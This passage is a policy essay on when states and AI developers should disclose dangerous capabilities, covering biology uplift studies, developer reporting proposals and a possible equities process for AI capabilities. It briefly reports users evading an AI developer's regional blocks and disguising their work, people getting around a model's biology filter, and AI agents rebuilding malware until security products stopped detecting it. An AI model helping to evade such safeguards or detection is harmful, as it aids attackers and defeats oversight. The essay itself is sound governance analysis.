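| Cheap, complete fix | Usually | Rarely | No | No |
| Fix reaches everyone | Through updates | Dose by dose | Site by site | Only if people change their habits |
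| Warning does not help attackers | Usually | Hard to ensure | Often | Often |
| Own side at risk | Yes, if it uses the software | Yes, if the disease spreads | Mainly once rivals copy the weapon | Mainly once rivals copy the method |

The last row matters for any review inside government. When an American agency keeps a Windows flaw secret, it endangers American hospitals, so other members of the VEP board have a reason to object. A new autonomous drone mainly endangers the adversary's soldiers, so a similar board might have no member with a reason to argue for disclosure.

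### How publication helps attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose comparing fields by how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm and how much it helps people who want to prevent it. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to apply it. They gain most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders gain if they learn something new, more people then look for a solution, a good solution exists, and it can spread at a reasonable cost.

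The framework has no formula, but a simple one captures its main factors. Let p be the chance that attackers get the knowledge without publication, s the chance that they get it with publication, and f the share of the harm that defenders can prevent because of the publication. Publishing reduces the expected harm when s(1 − f) is less than p, or

f > 1 − p/s.

Suppose publishing a software flaw raises attackers' chance of success from 30 to 60 percent (all numbers here are invented). Publication then helps if defenders can prevent more than half the harm. If patches prevent 80 percent, the expected harm falls from 30 to 12 percent of the full loss. Now suppose publishing a method for making a dangerous virus raises the chance from 5 to 20 percent. Defenders would have to prevent more than 75 percent of the harm for publication to help. If vaccines and treatments can prevent only 30 percent,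 the expected harm rises from 5 to 14 percent.

Shevlane and Dafoe draw the same contrast from real cases. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, which removes it completely. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote, so publishing research on such viruses may do little to help defenders. Flaws in physical security can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security and had followed its habits in a field where fixes are much more expensive.

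AI can also change the answer by raising p. If public AI models already gave attackers an 18 percent chance of getting the biological method, publishing it would be worthwhile if that raised the chance to 20 percent but prevented more than a tenth of the harm. This is the best argument for openness, but it is easy to misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers, because a state may be able to make a discovery that many weaker groups cannot. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result. Researchers should instead ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow.

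### Defensive research that looks offensive

In biology, some states have long said they are working only on defense. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but lets members keep dangerous microbes and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes, in types and amounts that those purposes justify. The same work can be legal or illegal depending on its aim. Vaccine research may require the pathogen, and a government that wants to know whether a rival's weapon would defeat its vaccines may be tempted to make something similar.

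In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, built a small production plant from commercial equipment, and planned to reproduce an altered form of anthrax. Officials described the projects as defensive, but a foreign observer could reasonably have mistaken them for the start of a weapons program.

Since 1987 the convention's members have exchanged yearly declarations to reduce such suspicions. The forms ask about high-containment laboratories, biodefense programs and their funding, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants, and past weapons programs. If a state is later found to have an undeclared laboratory, other members can ask why it was left out. But only about half of the members send a declaration in a typical year, many declarations are not public, and no inspectors check them. The Soviet Union took part while running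 a large secret weapons program, and critics noted that the United States had left the projects revealed in 2001 out of its declarations. An attempt to add inspections failed that same year, when the United States rejected the draft agreement.

The forms also have no questions about AI models or computing. A state could complete them truthfully without mentioning a model it had trained on its biodefense data.

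Testing AI for dangerous biological knowledge raises the same difficulty. An institute that checks whether a model would help make a weapon has to ask it for that help, so the institute's records may contain the model's most dangerous answers. Developers also struggle to judge their customers' purposes. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, describes research that the company stopped because it could not tell whether the aim was legitimate. KEYT, a California television station, reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. In its five case studies, users had evaded regional blocks and disguised their work. A government has little chance of judging a rival's purpose from a yearly form when a company that can read its users' requests struggles to judge theirs.

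### How much AI helps novices in biology

Evidence on how much AI helps people without training differs between computer tests and laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The study reports this as a 4.16-fold gain, which seems to be an odds ratio, since accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On one long-form virology test, novices with AI did no better than those with only the internet.

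A laboratory trial found that AI helped much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed 153 novices for eight weeks, giving some AI models and others only the internet. Overall success did not differ significantly between the groups, although AI reduced the time and number of attempts needed for one task. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The study concludes that good results on knowledge tests may overstate how much AI helps with physical work.

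In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that many failures in one task came from a planning step that required no laboratory skill. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice at this step, and 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task. Only 29 had followed a workable plan, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent. The AI models had often given wrong advice, but the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

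This is a good reason not to treat the 2025 trial as reassurance about current models, but it is not evidence that they would produce a significant gain. Nobody knows whether the people with wrong plans would have failed later anyway. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that governments should not rely on laboratory inexperience to keep people safe. The biosecurity group SecureBio published both analyses, so they are not independent of each other. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be much more informative than either.

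The nearest thing to a patch for this capability is a filter on the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate researchers. As with a software flaw, a person who finds a way around the filter can report it to the company, which can close the gap for every user at once. But the fix does not apply to other companies' models or to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

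### Drones and false voices

Shevlane and Dafoe use drones as an example of an attack that has no cheap, effective defense. A drone can reach many points on a large site from many directions, so guards cannot simply block its path. The Pentagon's multibillion-dollar request for counter-drone systems gives some idea of what defenses cost when no patch is available.

A warning can still help in war, since an army that knows a rival's drones ignore radio jamming will not waste money on jammers. But the state that owns the drones has little reason to give that warning, because its own population gains nothing until someone copies them, while the enemy gains immediately.

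Influence operations exploit trust that people need in ordinary life. Criminals once used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. Treating a familiar voice as proof of identity is a weakness, but people do business that way, and no update can remove it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that general warnings about fake text can backfire by making people distrust true information as well.

Detection helps only until the attacker adapts. The developers of Grover, an AI model that generates fake news articles, found that once a filter had removed the articles it could recognize, the rest were harder to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a computer espionage case in which a group linked to Russia ran AI agents that checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt the software until they no longer did. A propaganda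 agency could do the same with text that a platform had begun to block.

A particular campaign is easier to disclose than the ability to run campaigns. If a researcher gives a platform a list of 500 false accounts, the platform can delete all of them the same day. The operator can then create 500 more, and AI makes that cheaper.

### Three things a state or company can disclose

Besides reporting a flaw, a state or company can disclose that a capability exists, which tells people what to prepare for without explaining how to reproduce it. It can also disclose how the capability works by releasing the method, the code or the model's weights.

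Disclosing that a capability exists can prompt officials to act quickly. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest American banks, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The banks did not need the model's weights to start checking their systems.

Nuclear weapons show why disclosing that a danger exists should be treated separately from disclosing how to create it. Civil defense planners benefit from knowing how large an explosion could be and that fallout is dangerous, but, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The equivalent in biology would be telling health agencies that a model now lets untrained people complete a dangerous task, without naming the steps.

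Even a warning that doesn't reveal the method can help a rival, who learns that the capability works and can invest in copying it with less risk of failure. The warning may also achieve nothing if everyone already knows about the danger, or if the warning is too vague to believe. An independent evaluator with full access could make the warning more credible by confirming the claim and publishing only the conclusion.

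### Proposals for AI developers to warn governments

Several proposals would require or encourage companies to warn governments about dangerous capabilities. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise when AI speeds up their own research. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and computer hardware stocks, and for whistleblower protection. It concedes that test scores often miss important abilities, so officials may not be able to tell from a reported score how dangerous a system is.

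Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that large developers, including Anthropic itself, publish a risk report at least every six months on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI, and automated AI research. The reports would cover the models a company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to a government agency. Independent evaluators would see the unredacted reports, and the agency could seek fines if a company failed to report.

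Reports need to be frequent because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that these models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It also notes that the testing period for covered frontier models applies only to models that a company plans to release. The institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, suggests interpreting the existing voluntary framework to include internal models, requiring companies to give the government access to them, or having companies report on them regularly, for example monthly.

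If a company's internal lead lasts two months, a report every six months has a one-in-three chance of falling within it. A monthly report would give officials about six weeks' notice on average. Six weeks may be enough to patch some important software, but is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Who receives a disclosure also affects the balance between offense and defense. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency, rather than the NSA, to evaluate new models. An agency that breaks into foreign networks could treat a warning about a new capability as a reason to acquire it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that allied defenders need the same capabilities that justify restrictions. It recommends legal protection for developers who disclose, so that defenders do not have to depend on one company's voluntary reports.

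### What would oblige a government to warn anyone

All these proposals send information to governments, but very little requires governments to share what they know about their own capabilities. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum on giving national security staff the most advanced AI, requires a yearly review of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. It also directs intelligence agencies to study threatening foreign AI and the State Department to plan how to share their findings with allies. Its public text does not require officials to warn anyone outside the government about American capabilities. A classified annex might, but outsiders could not check whether officials obeyed it.

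The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes parts of Congress's main defense law, including provisions for a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models and a committee to study advanced AI. None of the provisions it lists requires a warning to outsiders.

International law sometimes requires states to warn others, but mostly about hazards and accidents. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. A 1986 convention requires states to report certain nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to determine whether using a new weapon would be lawful, but not to publish their findings.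 The United States has not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a duty to notify legislatures of offensive autonomous operations that could harm civilians. The government would confirm that it had done an internal review and state its conclusion on proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. It could keep the underlying evidence secret, and defensive tools would be exempt. The paper acknowledges a serious loophole. Because the duty begins only when the government itself makes a particular finding, a government could avoid notifying anyone by not making it.

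Published rules would make some evasions riskier for governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States codify how its agencies use AI, including guarantees about how the models behave, audits whenever an agency removes a guarantee, and a public process for changing the rules. Breaking a public commitment can damage a government's reputation, but only if someone finds out. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told The Morning Dispatch that if companies built harmful capabilities and governments used them, "we wouldn't know".

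Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which officials keep their tests of AI models classified but publish the thresholds that trigger a review. The public would learn which capabilities the government considers dangerous, but not how to produce them. Tech Policy Press also describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress of serious incidents. These reports would not cover a dangerous capability that an agency was using successfully, because they are made only after something goes wrong.

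### What an equities process for capabilities would have to decide

No published proposal since 2025 appears to set out a full equities process for AI capabilities. The plan to notify legislatures comes closest, but it covers operations, not the capabilities behind them. The outline here is inferred from the VEP and its weaknesses, and no government is known to be considering it.

Such a process would need a trigger that agencies could not avoid by declining to make a finding. The trigger could be based on contracts and computing records, which are easier to audit than private judgments. An agency might have to submit any model it runs with safeguards removed, or any that scores above the best public model on a classified test. The rule would also have to cover contractors who run such a model for an agency.

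The board would also need more choices than keeping a capability secret or fully disclosing it. Deleting a model does not stop others from building one like it, and publishing its weights could give anyone the capability. The board could tell the public that the capability exists, tell defenders what to prepare for, give them access to the model, or stop the work. For biology, it would first have to decide whether the work was protective, because the Biological Weapons Convention does not allow a state to keep a biological weapon, however useful. People outside the agency doing the research should make that judgment.

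The review board's membership would have to vary with the capability. Health and Human Services, which has no permanent seat on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process board, would need a vote on biological capabilities. Agencies that protect elections should take part in decisions about influence operations. For autonomous weapons, the government might have to appoint someone to argue for civilians, because perhaps no existing agency has a strong interest in doing so.

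The government should decide when to give a warning based on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose an agency has a capability that public models will match in six months. If defenders need two weeks to install a patch, the agency could wait five and a half months and still warn them in time. If they need 24 months to build up vaccine stocks and disease monitoring, they will be unprepared for 18 months even if the agency warns them today, and each month of delay adds another. Anthropic's framework similarly argues that the most important protective investments take years and cannot start in a crisis. Secrecy is therefore hardest to justify for the capabilities that take longest to defend against, unless the warning itself would substantially help attackers.

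When the board lets an agency keep a capability secret, it could also require the agency to fund defenses against it. An agency that received $100 million to automate influence operations abroad might have to set aside $50 million for detecting similar operations at home. This would limit a tilt toward offense even when there is no flaw to report. The right proportion would depend on how much the defensive money could achieve. An auditor would also have to check how the money was spent, because agencies could relabel existing projects as defensive.
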